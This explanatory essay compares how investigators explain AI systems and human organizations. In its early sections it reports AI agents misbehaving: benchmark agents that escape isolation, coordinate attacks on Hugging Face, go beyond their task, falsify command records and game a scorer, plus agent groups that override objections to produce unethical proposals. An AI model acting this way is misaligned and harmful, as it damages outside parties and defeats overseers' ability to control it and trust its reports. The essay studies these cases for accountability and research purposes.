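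The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing, compared with 22.2 percent on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. *How to train your model organism* (2026), a later study of 163 models with planted biases, found that investigators who could only talk to a model succeeded much more often if it mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

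The agent sometimes had the evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion. In one case it received summaries describing a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, which was the planted behavior, but it reported that the model flattered its users. GM's staff made a similar mistake with the police report on the Wisconsin crash. A tool meant to make models more honest also did harm, partly because the models reported faults they didn't have.

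### Traits nobody planted

In these tests, researchers plant an objective in a model and withhold it from the investigators. Success shows that investigators can find some planted objectives, but it is weaker evidence that they could find a trait that nobody chose.

A researcher who plants a trait starts with a short description of it, which an investigator can succeed by guessing, but a trait that arises by accident may have no short description. Sheshadri and colleagues add that fine-tuning for one narrow behavior changes only a small part of a model's activations, so their models may be easier to investigate than ones in which a problem has developed "more diffusely." Their investigators also knew there was something to find.

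This matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose one model in five has a harmful trait and audits never raise false alarms. If an audit finds 58 percent of such traits, a model that passes still has about a 10 percent chance of having one. If it finds only 22.2 percent, the chance is about 16 percent. Nobody knows whether either rate applies to traits that weren't planted deliberately.

There is some direct evidence about traits that no trainer intended. One of Anthropic's agents, searching a version of Claude with no planted goal, found what the company called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, in which conversations drift into spiritual language. Wang and colleagues found that their toxic persona feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on their misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive,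 so the feature's activity was a sign of a different kind of misbehavior from the one in which it was identified.

The researchers also found a harmful trait that nobody at OpenAI had known about. The version of GPT-4o without safety training, which the company had trained to answer every request and used for internal tests, sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users who hadn't mentioned it. The 44 test questions happened to include four from vulnerable users. The researchers had to work backwards from the behavior to its cause, as Coate did. They thought training the model to answer everything had probably caused it.

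## Groups of AI agents and their logs

Companies now often give one large job to several AI agents. An agent is a language model with a role and some tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. One agent may divide up the work while the others each do a part and exchange messages, much as employees do. But a computer can store every message and the reasoning each agent writes before it acts, and researchers can run the same group again on the same task, a combination that no inquiry into a human organization has had.

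In July 2026, a group of agents that nobody had meant to create attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files, but investigators still had trouble working out why the agents attacked.

### The same model alone and in a group

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that follows its developer's principles when working alone also follows them in a group. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1. They wrote 12 tasks in which harmful choices bring better business results.

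Ten tasks required a consulting proposal, and the researchers modeled each task on misconduct that a U.S. federal agency had penalized. In one, a bank wants higher profits from lending and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minorities who pay late fees and refinance. In the group version, agents with roles such as research director or web-search intern emailed one another, and one of them wrote the proposal. In the single-agent version, the agent received the list of roles and had to simulate the team's discussion before writing the proposal.

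The remaining two tasks were to build software. One program had to pick the 50 news articles that would attract the most views from a collection in which false articles tended to attract more views than true ones. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the lowest cost. In the group version, a manager agent split the work among coding agents, which approved one another's code.

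Other language models graded the proposals on business value and on how well they followed the principles in Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. The researchers call the second grade an ethics score. For the software, they measured views or costs, and counted false articles or missed cases of sepsis. They repeated each consulting task 15 times and each software task 50 times. The table shows the group's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

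| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News articles | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

Part of the consulting gap came from refusals, which received top ethics scores and were more common when an agent worked alone. Without them, the gap on the original seven-point scale fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points. The researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. Proposals from single agents averaged 0.72 and those from groups averaged 0.38, but each proposal had only one rater, and none of the raters was an ethics specialist.

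With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared on two kinds of task but not on the third. Groups of OpenAI's GPT models mostly showed no gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group, and GPT-5-mini agents often couldn't format their emails correctly. The results therefore show that a group can behave worse than its members would alone, but not that groups generally do.

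### What happened to the objections

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out what went wrong. Agents with a narrow job, such as projecting revenue, tended not to consider ethics. Agents with broader roles sometimes objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. A group can finish a job even if one member refuses, whereas a single agent's refusal ends it. The mouse experiment by Falk and colleagues had a similar rule, under which one willing participant was enough.

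In one run of the bank task, the group recommended targeting zip codes with low household incomes even though agents had raised ethical objections. It responded to the objections by adding a plan to document business reasons for the targeting, so that the bank could defend itself to regulators. An investigator who later found those documents would see a careful rationale and no sign that anyone had objected.

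The written description of one news program listed limiting misinformation as a goal, but a different agent had written the ranking code, which put articles with higher misinformation scores first. Of the 50 articles the program chose, 44 were false, compared with 10 for a program written by a single agent. The researchers write that neither agent in the group could see the other's work, but also that the coding agents shared a codebase, so the agents may have been able to see each other's work and not looked. In another run, an agent that had written a more balanced ranking approved another agent's plan to maximize misinformation without mentioning the conflict.

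These examples resemble divided knowledge in human groups, but the evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence for what caused it. The researchers measured the gap over many runs but inferred its causes from reading transcripts. They also tried 90 versions of the consulting group, with 3 to 16 agents, and found that the gap didn't depend strongly on how the group was organized. Repeating the news task with the limit on misinformation copied into every agent's instructions would test the causes more directly. If the gap closed, the division of work would probably explain it, and if it didn't, the way agents approved one another's code would be a more likely cause.

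### Whether structure can make agents more reliable

Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, is more optimistic about groups. He argues that human institutions use auditors and reviewers to catch mistakes rather than relying on everyone being trustworthy, and that designers of AI systems could do the same.

His example is a system that writes documents. An agent called the Composer drafts the text, the Corroborator checks it against the sources, and the Critic judges the argument without seeing the sources. The software blocks the Critic's access to them, so this doesn't depend on the Critic following instructions. A draft has to satisfy both reviewers.

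Across 474 tasks, the Corroborator classified 52 percent of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. The system completed 69 percent of the tasks, after an average of 4.3 rounds, and quality scores rose by 79 percent between the first draft and the accepted one. The system at first tried to invent content for one task that it couldn't do honestly with the material it had. Over five rounds it moved toward refusing and suggesting alternatives, although nobody had told it to.

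Waites calls his case studies illustrative observations, not controlled experiments. He didn't compare the system with a single agent or with a version in which the Critic could read the sources, so the figures don't show that separating the roles helped. Part of the rise in quality also follows from the design of the process, because a draft left it only when the reviewers accepted it. All the agents used models from one family, and the system wrote the paper's text under his direction.

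The two papers are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. In Shen and colleagues' software teams, agents reviewed code while building their own parts and tended to run the existing tests and approve it, whereas Waites's reviewers only reviewed. The papers also measure different things. A Corroborator could approve the bank's lending plan if every figure in it matched the sources.

### The attack on Hugging Face

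In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered that they could leave messages for one another, and a shared message board developed. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

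Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it provided computing credits, and they used about $400,000 worth. It could also remove non-public information from the report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

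### How the investigators inferred a motive

An agent's motive here means what its written reasoning and actions suggest it was trying to achieve. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

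The order of events supports this. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks may be impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents that cheated usually had one of these. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct final answer to any task. But they believed that the scoring program would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't reached the answer properly, so information about the scorer could have been very useful to them, and more answers would not have helped much.

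The belief was false. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Someone who knew only how the scoring worked would have found the attack baffling, but the written reasoning explained it by recording the mistaken belief.

The investigators also had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. Each agent could have several labels, and these were among them:

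| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents, and solutions or records of other attempts as the main motive for about 30 percent. The investigators thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart, so the explanation reported in July was incomplete rather than wrong. They did not have time to check the labels carefully. Because all 100 agents joined in the same hour, they may not be typical of those that started the attack.

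### Whether the group had a purpose of its own

One agent wasn't a main coordinator of the attack, though it looked like a leader. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. It was also more ambitious than most in hoping that Hugging Face's computers might be running the programs the agents were supposed to hack.

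Only a quarter of the 100 agents were labeled as having an assignment, so orders explain little of the attack. Most seem to have read the same board and made similar choices. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined. Most members' own reasoning favored what the group did, so the attack isn't a group-level result.

Some agents did act for the group, running experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but give the others information. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so this behavior may have come from training rather than from a purpose that emerged on the board. The investigation didn't cover that question.

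The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task. One went ahead anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Engineers at NASA came to regard O-ring damage as acceptable, but in the sample of transcripts that the investigators checked on this point, no agent concluded that the attack was a legitimate part of the test. One agent called the attack malicious and did not take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

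### How sure the investigators were

Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of its mistakes went unnoticed for a while, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second analysis, it suggested the first might have been too harsh, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lies in this work but couldn't rule them out.

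The records were also incomplete, and the investigators estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified the record of a command or its result. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but skillful tampering would have been harder to spot.

The biggest limitation was that Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the main model, which ran about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So nobody could test, for example, whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if they had been told that no program would read their transcripts. Shen and colleagues could repeat a task 50 times, but Wijk and colleagues, like most investigators, had only a single event to interpret.

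### The khipu problem

The Inca recorded information on knotted cords called khipus. Khipus survive, but the practice of reading them has been lost. Tallam (2026) argues in *The Khipu Problem* that the same could happen to the records of AI systems. A company might keep every message, approval and software version, and still have nobody who could tell which of these belonged to a given action or who had authorized it.

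Tallam calls keeping the records trace retention, and being able to read them as one action interpretive continuity. A reader has interpretive continuity if the records alone, without the memories of insiders, are enough to establish seven things:

- which events belonged to the action;
- who asked for it;
- who had the authority to allow it;
- what limits applied;
- what information the system used, ignored or couldn't reach;
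- which software ran;
- what the outcome was.

The condition depends on the reader, so an archive that an engineer can follow may be useless to a court. Tallam also distinguishes between evidence that is missing, evidence that is ambiguous, and evidence that is complete but that nobody can interpret. Storing more data is an obvious remedy only for missing evidence.

The argument relies on definitions and hypothetical examples, such as a reviewer trying to judge whether an AI system was right to deny a request. Tallam reports no experiment and doesn't estimate how often records become unreadable. The definition is all-or-nothing, so a reader who can establish six of the seven points counts the same as one who can establish none.

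Older cases make the idea plausible. Garfinkel's assistants struggled to use the clinic's files, and according to Vaughan, outsiders misread NASA's waivers.

The Hugging Face records give the argument mixed support. The investigators at first thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a joint project, but it was part of an agent's name. They corrected this on their third visit, when they had a much fuller set of transcripts, so missing records may have been part of the problem.

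Another observation fits Tallam's argument better. Agents often seemed to understand at once very short messages that the investigators thought gave too little context. The investigators suggested that this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, OpenAI had switched off the model best able to explain many of these messages.

Even perfect records would not settle who had authority. OpenAI had assigned the tasks, but some agents treated approval from the board as permission. A log can show that other agents approved a malicious change, but a person has to decide whether that approval carries any authority.

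Researchers could test the khipu argument by giving the same logs to outsiders and to the people who ran the system, then asking both groups questions with known answers. If the outsiders did as well as the insiders, keeping the records would be enough, at least for that system. Repeating the test with new outsiders several years later would show whether the records had become harder to read.

### Before the logs began

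With the logs, the investigators could answer several questions that inquiries into human organizations often can't. They could identify the agent that started the main board, follow the spread of the attack hour by hour, and show that agents had recognized the attack as out of bounds before joining it.

But the logs cover only a short period, and OpenAI chose the dates of the investigation, 26 June to 13 July. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company says the behavior behind the attack emerged more than two months before the incident. Explaining why it emerged would require records of the models' training. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior, and that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Tracing the main model's internal computations might also help, if OpenAI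 let researchers use that model again.

The agents' logs also can't show why OpenAI's staff made their decisions. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in the shared system the agents used to communicate, and a security investigation began the next day. OpenAI paused some tests and replaced the system on 6 July, which erased the messages on an earlier board. It approved a restart on 7 July, and agents were communicating again by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In its technical report, OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe.

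Wijk and colleagues' work did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of the company's own investigation. To learn who approved the restart and what they knew about the earlier messages, an investigator would need OpenAI's emails and minutes, and interviews with its staff.

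## Whether networks are easier to explain than organizations

A full explanation of the Hugging Face attack would have to cover both the agents and the company that ran them. It isn't obvious which is harder to explain, because a network is easier to rerun but a company's records are easier to read.

### Two cases side by side

In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In the addition example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered that 36 + 59 is 95. The two cases have little in common, but an investigator can ask the same questions about both:

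| Question | Boeing's redesign of MCAS | The model's sum |
|---|---|---|
| Is the record complete? | No, there are gaps about who knew what | Yes for the computation, usually not for the training |
| Can anyone rerun it with one thing changed? | No | Yes |
| Can a person read the parts? | Mostly | Only after researchers find and label features |
| Can anyone test an explanation? | Only against other evidence | Yes, by intervening |
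| Does studying it change it? | Yes | The weights stay the same |

A researcher can save every activation in a network, but this record covers only a moment of computation. The weights come from months of training on data that outsiders rarely see. Boeing's files have gaps, but they go back years before the decision.

Nobody can return to the meeting in Everett, tell Michael Teal that MCAS relied on one sensor, and see whether he still approves the redesign. But after the Lion Air crash, investigators were able to rerun the plane's behavior in a simulator. MCAS was ordinary software, so its behavior was about as repeatable as a network's.

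People can read most of Boeing's records because a company works only if its employees understand one another's messages. A network can be trained without anyone being able to understand the numbers that one layer passes to the next.

An old email could disprove the claim that Teal approved the redesign because he didn't know about the single sensor, but an experiment couldn't. The researchers who studied the sum could make predictions and check them, and one prediction failed when the model answered 91 instead of the 92 their account implied.

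What Boeing's staff knew also changed during the inquiry. Teal, for example, learned about the slow-reaction test while preparing for his interview. Running a network doesn't change its weights, but a model may act differently if its input suggests that it is being tested. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they believed a program would check their transcripts.

This pair of cases favors the network, because adding two small numbers is much simpler than redesigning part of an airplane. An investigator could probably find out in an afternoon how Boeing's payroll office calculates overtime, while the researchers couldn't find what had prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku to consider a possible heart attack. Some of the difference in the table therefore comes from how complicated the behavior is rather than from the kind of system that produced it.

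### The case that programs are easier to question

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argued that a court can find out more about a program than about a person. They accepted that it is, in general, mathematically impossible to tell what a program will do by reading its code, and that one has to run it. But a court that wants to know whether an employer discriminated can submit the same application to the program twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the scores.

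Even an honest hiring manager can't reliably answer the same question about herself. Kleinberg and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson's evidence that people often don't know what influenced their choices. The employer's past decisions may not help either. If a firm has hired 10 people in five years and 20 qualifications could have mattered, the court has too few cases to tell whether the firm passed over equally qualified women.

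The argument depends on a distinction between two programs. The screener scores the applicants, and the trainer builds the screener from data about past employees. People decide which data the trainer uses and which outcome the screener should predict. A police department that chooses arrests as the outcome will favor applicants likely to make many arrests, and may overlook people who would get on well with residents. An investigator can look up that choice, but would have to guess what a human recruiter was looking for.

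Changing an applicant's stated sex has no effect on a program that never receives it, so this test can miss a program that relies on something correlated with sex. Kleinberg and colleagues limited their claim to decisions that an organization makes many times and for which it has stored the screener, the trainer and the data. They wanted the law to require such records, and warned that without safeguards discrimination could become harder to detect.

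Neither the redesign nor the sum fits these conditions well. Boeing enlarged MCAS once, so there is no long series of similar decisions to compare. Knowing what outcome a language model learned to predict explains much less than knowing the same about a hiring program. Most of a language model's early training consists of predicting the next word, whether the text is a sum, a poem or medical advice, so that goal doesn't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku adds along two separate paths.

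Researchers who work on networks have other reasons for optimism. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay on why artificial networks are easier to study than brains, starts by noting that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about training, which researchers can measure, repeat and manipulate.

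Researchers have learned this way that a network can spend a long time apparently just memorizing its examples and then suddenly start solving new ones, which is called grokking. They can save copies of the network before and after the change and compare them. An inquiry into the MCAS redesign can't make the same comparison, because there are no working copies of Boeing from 2016. But repeating the training of a large commercial model would be very expensive, so this advantage is greatest for small networks.

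### The case that networks are harder

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) also starts from complete access to the network but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognize objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights. People who understand every line of the code and can inspect every weight still can't say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

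One account links understanding to compression, meaning how far a description can be shortened and still work. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for playing Go well. Everyday knowledge may be even harder to shorten. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song mentions red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a network that has learned them has to store them somehow. If most of what a network has learned is like this, there may be no short explanation of the whole network.

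This is a better argument against explaining a whole network than against explaining one answer. The method Claude 3.5 Haiku used for 36 + 59 has a fairly short description. Grokking also suggests that networks sometimes compress themselves, since measures of a network's internal complexity usually fall when it starts solving new examples. The facts about balloons would still take up space, but an investigator rarely needs all of them, just as the House committee didn't need to understand everything Boeing did.

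Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope behind this research the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand how networks handle new cases. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the conjecture is true, and it remains unproved. Investigators of organizations seldom have to worry about this, because people wrote the memos for other people to read. Even in the example of the three reviewers, where the group's decision matched nobody's reasoning, nine readable votes were enough to explain it.

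Memos also record reasons, as Boeing's coordination sheets did for rating an MCAS failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic. Training produces no comparable record of why a network acquired one method of addition rather than another, though a researcher may be able to work out the reason by varying the training.

People can give false reasons for an organization's decisions, for example to impress Congress, which isn't a concern with a graph of a network's features. An investigator of a company starts with plenty of explanations and has to find out which are true. Researchers studying a network have better ways to test an explanation but often struggle to come up with one.

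### A chip that engineers already understood

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much full access to a system helps a researcher understand it. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers; Atari's game console used an almost identical chip. Another team had already photographed the inside of the 6502 and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) were connected. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

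Unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, Jonas and Kording already knew how the processor worked. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the circuits that carry it out. An instruction might be to add two numbers held in registers, small storage areas on the chip. Engineering students learn how adders are made of simpler circuits called gates, and gates of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead to that description.

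One of these methods is to damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. The researchers disabled the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors each stopped two games when disabled, and 186 each stopped only one. Disabling any of the rest stopped none of the games.

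None of the 186 transistors is a specialist, such as a "Donkey Kong transistor," though they might look like it. Suppose a chip has a circuit for subtraction and, of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong subtracts while starting up. Damaging the circuit would stop only that one of the three, but it would also stop a fourth game that subtracts while starting up.

The other methods gave similarly misleading results. Some transistors' activity closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brains, but these were a by-product of the computation. A statistical method for finding which regions influence each other got some links right and missed others. When the researchers reduced all the transistors' activity to six patterns, they recovered the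 chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information.

### Why unlimited experiments aren't enough

Disabling one part at a time can't reveal backups. If either of two parts can do a job alone, disabling either one has no effect, and a researcher may conclude that neither matters. Testing every pair of transistors on this chip would take about 6.2 million experiments per game (3,510 × 3,509 ÷ 2), and testing every pair of weights in a network with a billion weights would take about 500 quadrillion. A researcher therefore needs some idea of how the system works to choose which experiments are worth doing.

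Jonas and Kording made much the same point about their own study. They could have searched for adders if they had known that the chip had them, and damaging transistors would have taught them more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. They used whole games because neuroscientists can't make an animal perform a single mental operation. Engineers do understand the chip, so although the study shows that complete data and standard methods weren't enough, it doesn't show that better-designed experiments would fail.

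The tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku were closer to what Jonas and Kording had wanted. In the Dallas example, the researchers had a hypothesis that predicted a specific answer, "Sacramento," which is much more informative than a game failing to start. But Jonas and Kording could compare their results with an engineering textbook, and no such textbook exists for a language model, so its researchers can't easily tell how much they have missed.

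An earlier parable, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, mocks the same kind of reasoning. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer and finds that the ones with display problems all have damaged video cards. She learns that the card is necessary for video, but still doesn't know how a computer works. Inquiries can also mistake a necessary part for an explanation. If Andrew Crisp's phone had run out of battery on the afternoon of 27 March 2020, the meeting in Victoria might have gone differently, but his working phone doesn't explain why security guards were chosen.

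### Replies to the microprocessor study

*Testing our tools* (2016), a blog post about an early version of the paper, treated the study as a test of neuroscience's techniques on something people fully understand, and agreed that the techniques had failed. A later post, *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), questioned the premise that the brain works like a supercomputer. If it doesn't, methods that fail on a chip might still work on a brain.

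Jonas and Kording also warned against generalizing from chips to brains, but saw little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. Another difference is that engineers designed the chip in modules, while nobody laid out the parts of a trained artificial network, which probably makes the network harder to explain.

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proposes that understanding a system means having a summary of it that is both faithful and short. Storing a simulation of the whole system isn't enough. By this standard, neither the perfect copy of the 6502 nor a complete file of a network's weights counts as understanding.

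A network's activity can sometimes be described briefly. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network of 5,000 neurons whose connections keep its activity within six dimensions, so six numbers can describe the activity of all 5,000. But Jonas and Kording also reduced their chip's activity to six patterns and learned little from them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that compressing a file into a zip file makes it shorter but no easier to understand.

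### Whether people ask more of machines

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) argues that critics of opaque AI may be holding it to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. The reasons a judge or a loan officer gives for a decision are good enough for most purposes, even though they don't reveal the mental process behind it and the person may be mistaken about that process.

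Zerilli and colleagues thought explanations from AI should be pitched at the same practical level. They criticized a 2018 report in which a UK House of Lords committee said regulators should be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as medicine and law, even if it was less accurate. They argued that people in those fields can't explain their own thinking to that standard, and that the rule could keep out tools that make better decisions.

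People may commonly overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this is why people object to opaque algorithms but accept the same opacity in judges and doctors.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks the argument into two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want opaque AI to be more transparent.

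Whether the first premise is true depends on the question, since a network can be easier to rerun than a person but harder to read. The second premise is weaker, because if judges and programs are equally opaque, that could be a reason to require more of both. It may also be reasonable to require more of programs than of judges, because judges have a right to keep some of their thoughts private, and recording a program's activations invades nobody's privacy.

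The double standard is easiest to defend when a machine malfunctions because of a technical detail. MCAS pushed the nose down because the angle of attack seemed too high. That is the kind of explanation a person might give, and it is true but almost useless. To prevent another crash, engineers had to know that MCAS took its reading from one sensor and could activate repeatedly.

The practical standard works better for someone whose bank has refused her a loan. She needs to know which fact to correct or dispute, and a graph with hundreds of nodes would help her less than a sentence about her income. The bank's engineers may still need the graph if the program keeps rejecting applicants it should approve.

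### Mechanism, justification and responsibility

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "explanation" for different things. The graph of 36 + 59 explains the mechanism by which the model arrived at 95. It doesn't justify the answer, which anybody can do by adding the numbers, without knowing anything about the model. At least for small, repeatable behaviors, mechanisms are easier to explain in networks than in organizations, because researchers can rerun a network and intervene in it.

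A justification is usually easier to get from an organization than from a network, because rules often require organizations to write one down. Boeing had to argue that MCAS was safe, and investigators could check that argument without knowing what had motivated anyone. For instance, they could ask whether a pilot dealing with several warnings at once would react as fast as Boeing assumed.

A network doesn't come with such a document unless people write it. In a summary of work on this subject, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute says an explanation of an algorithm's purpose should cover the goal, how the designers expressed it mathematically, and the tests and data they used to check performance. The organization that built the system has to supply all of that.

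Responsibility depends even more on the organization. A network can meet Thompson's test of causing harm, but the other test, whether somebody acted in ignorance or under compulsion, makes sense only for people. Kleinberg and colleagues are optimistic about questioning algorithms, but they also wrote that the weak point of every algorithm is the humans who build it.

Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the statistical properties of a decision-making program are only loosely connected to what happens to people, so anyone assessing its harms has to examine the organization and the politics around it. On that view, even a perfect explanation of the program would leave out much of what matters.

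There is also a risk that people will stop asking for explanations. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues report in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* that people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. If that also holds outside their research, a company could face less pressure to explain a harmful decision when a program made it than when a person did, even though the program might be easier to examine.

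Explaining a mechanism can still help an investigator find the people responsible. If a harmful decision resulted from the outcome a hiring program was trained to predict, somebody chose that outcome, and there may be a record of the choice.

But somebody still has to look for that record, and they may not find it even when the mechanism is clear. Although investigators know why MCAS pushed the nose down on both flights, they still don't know whether anyone had told Mark Forkner about the redesign when he asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual.
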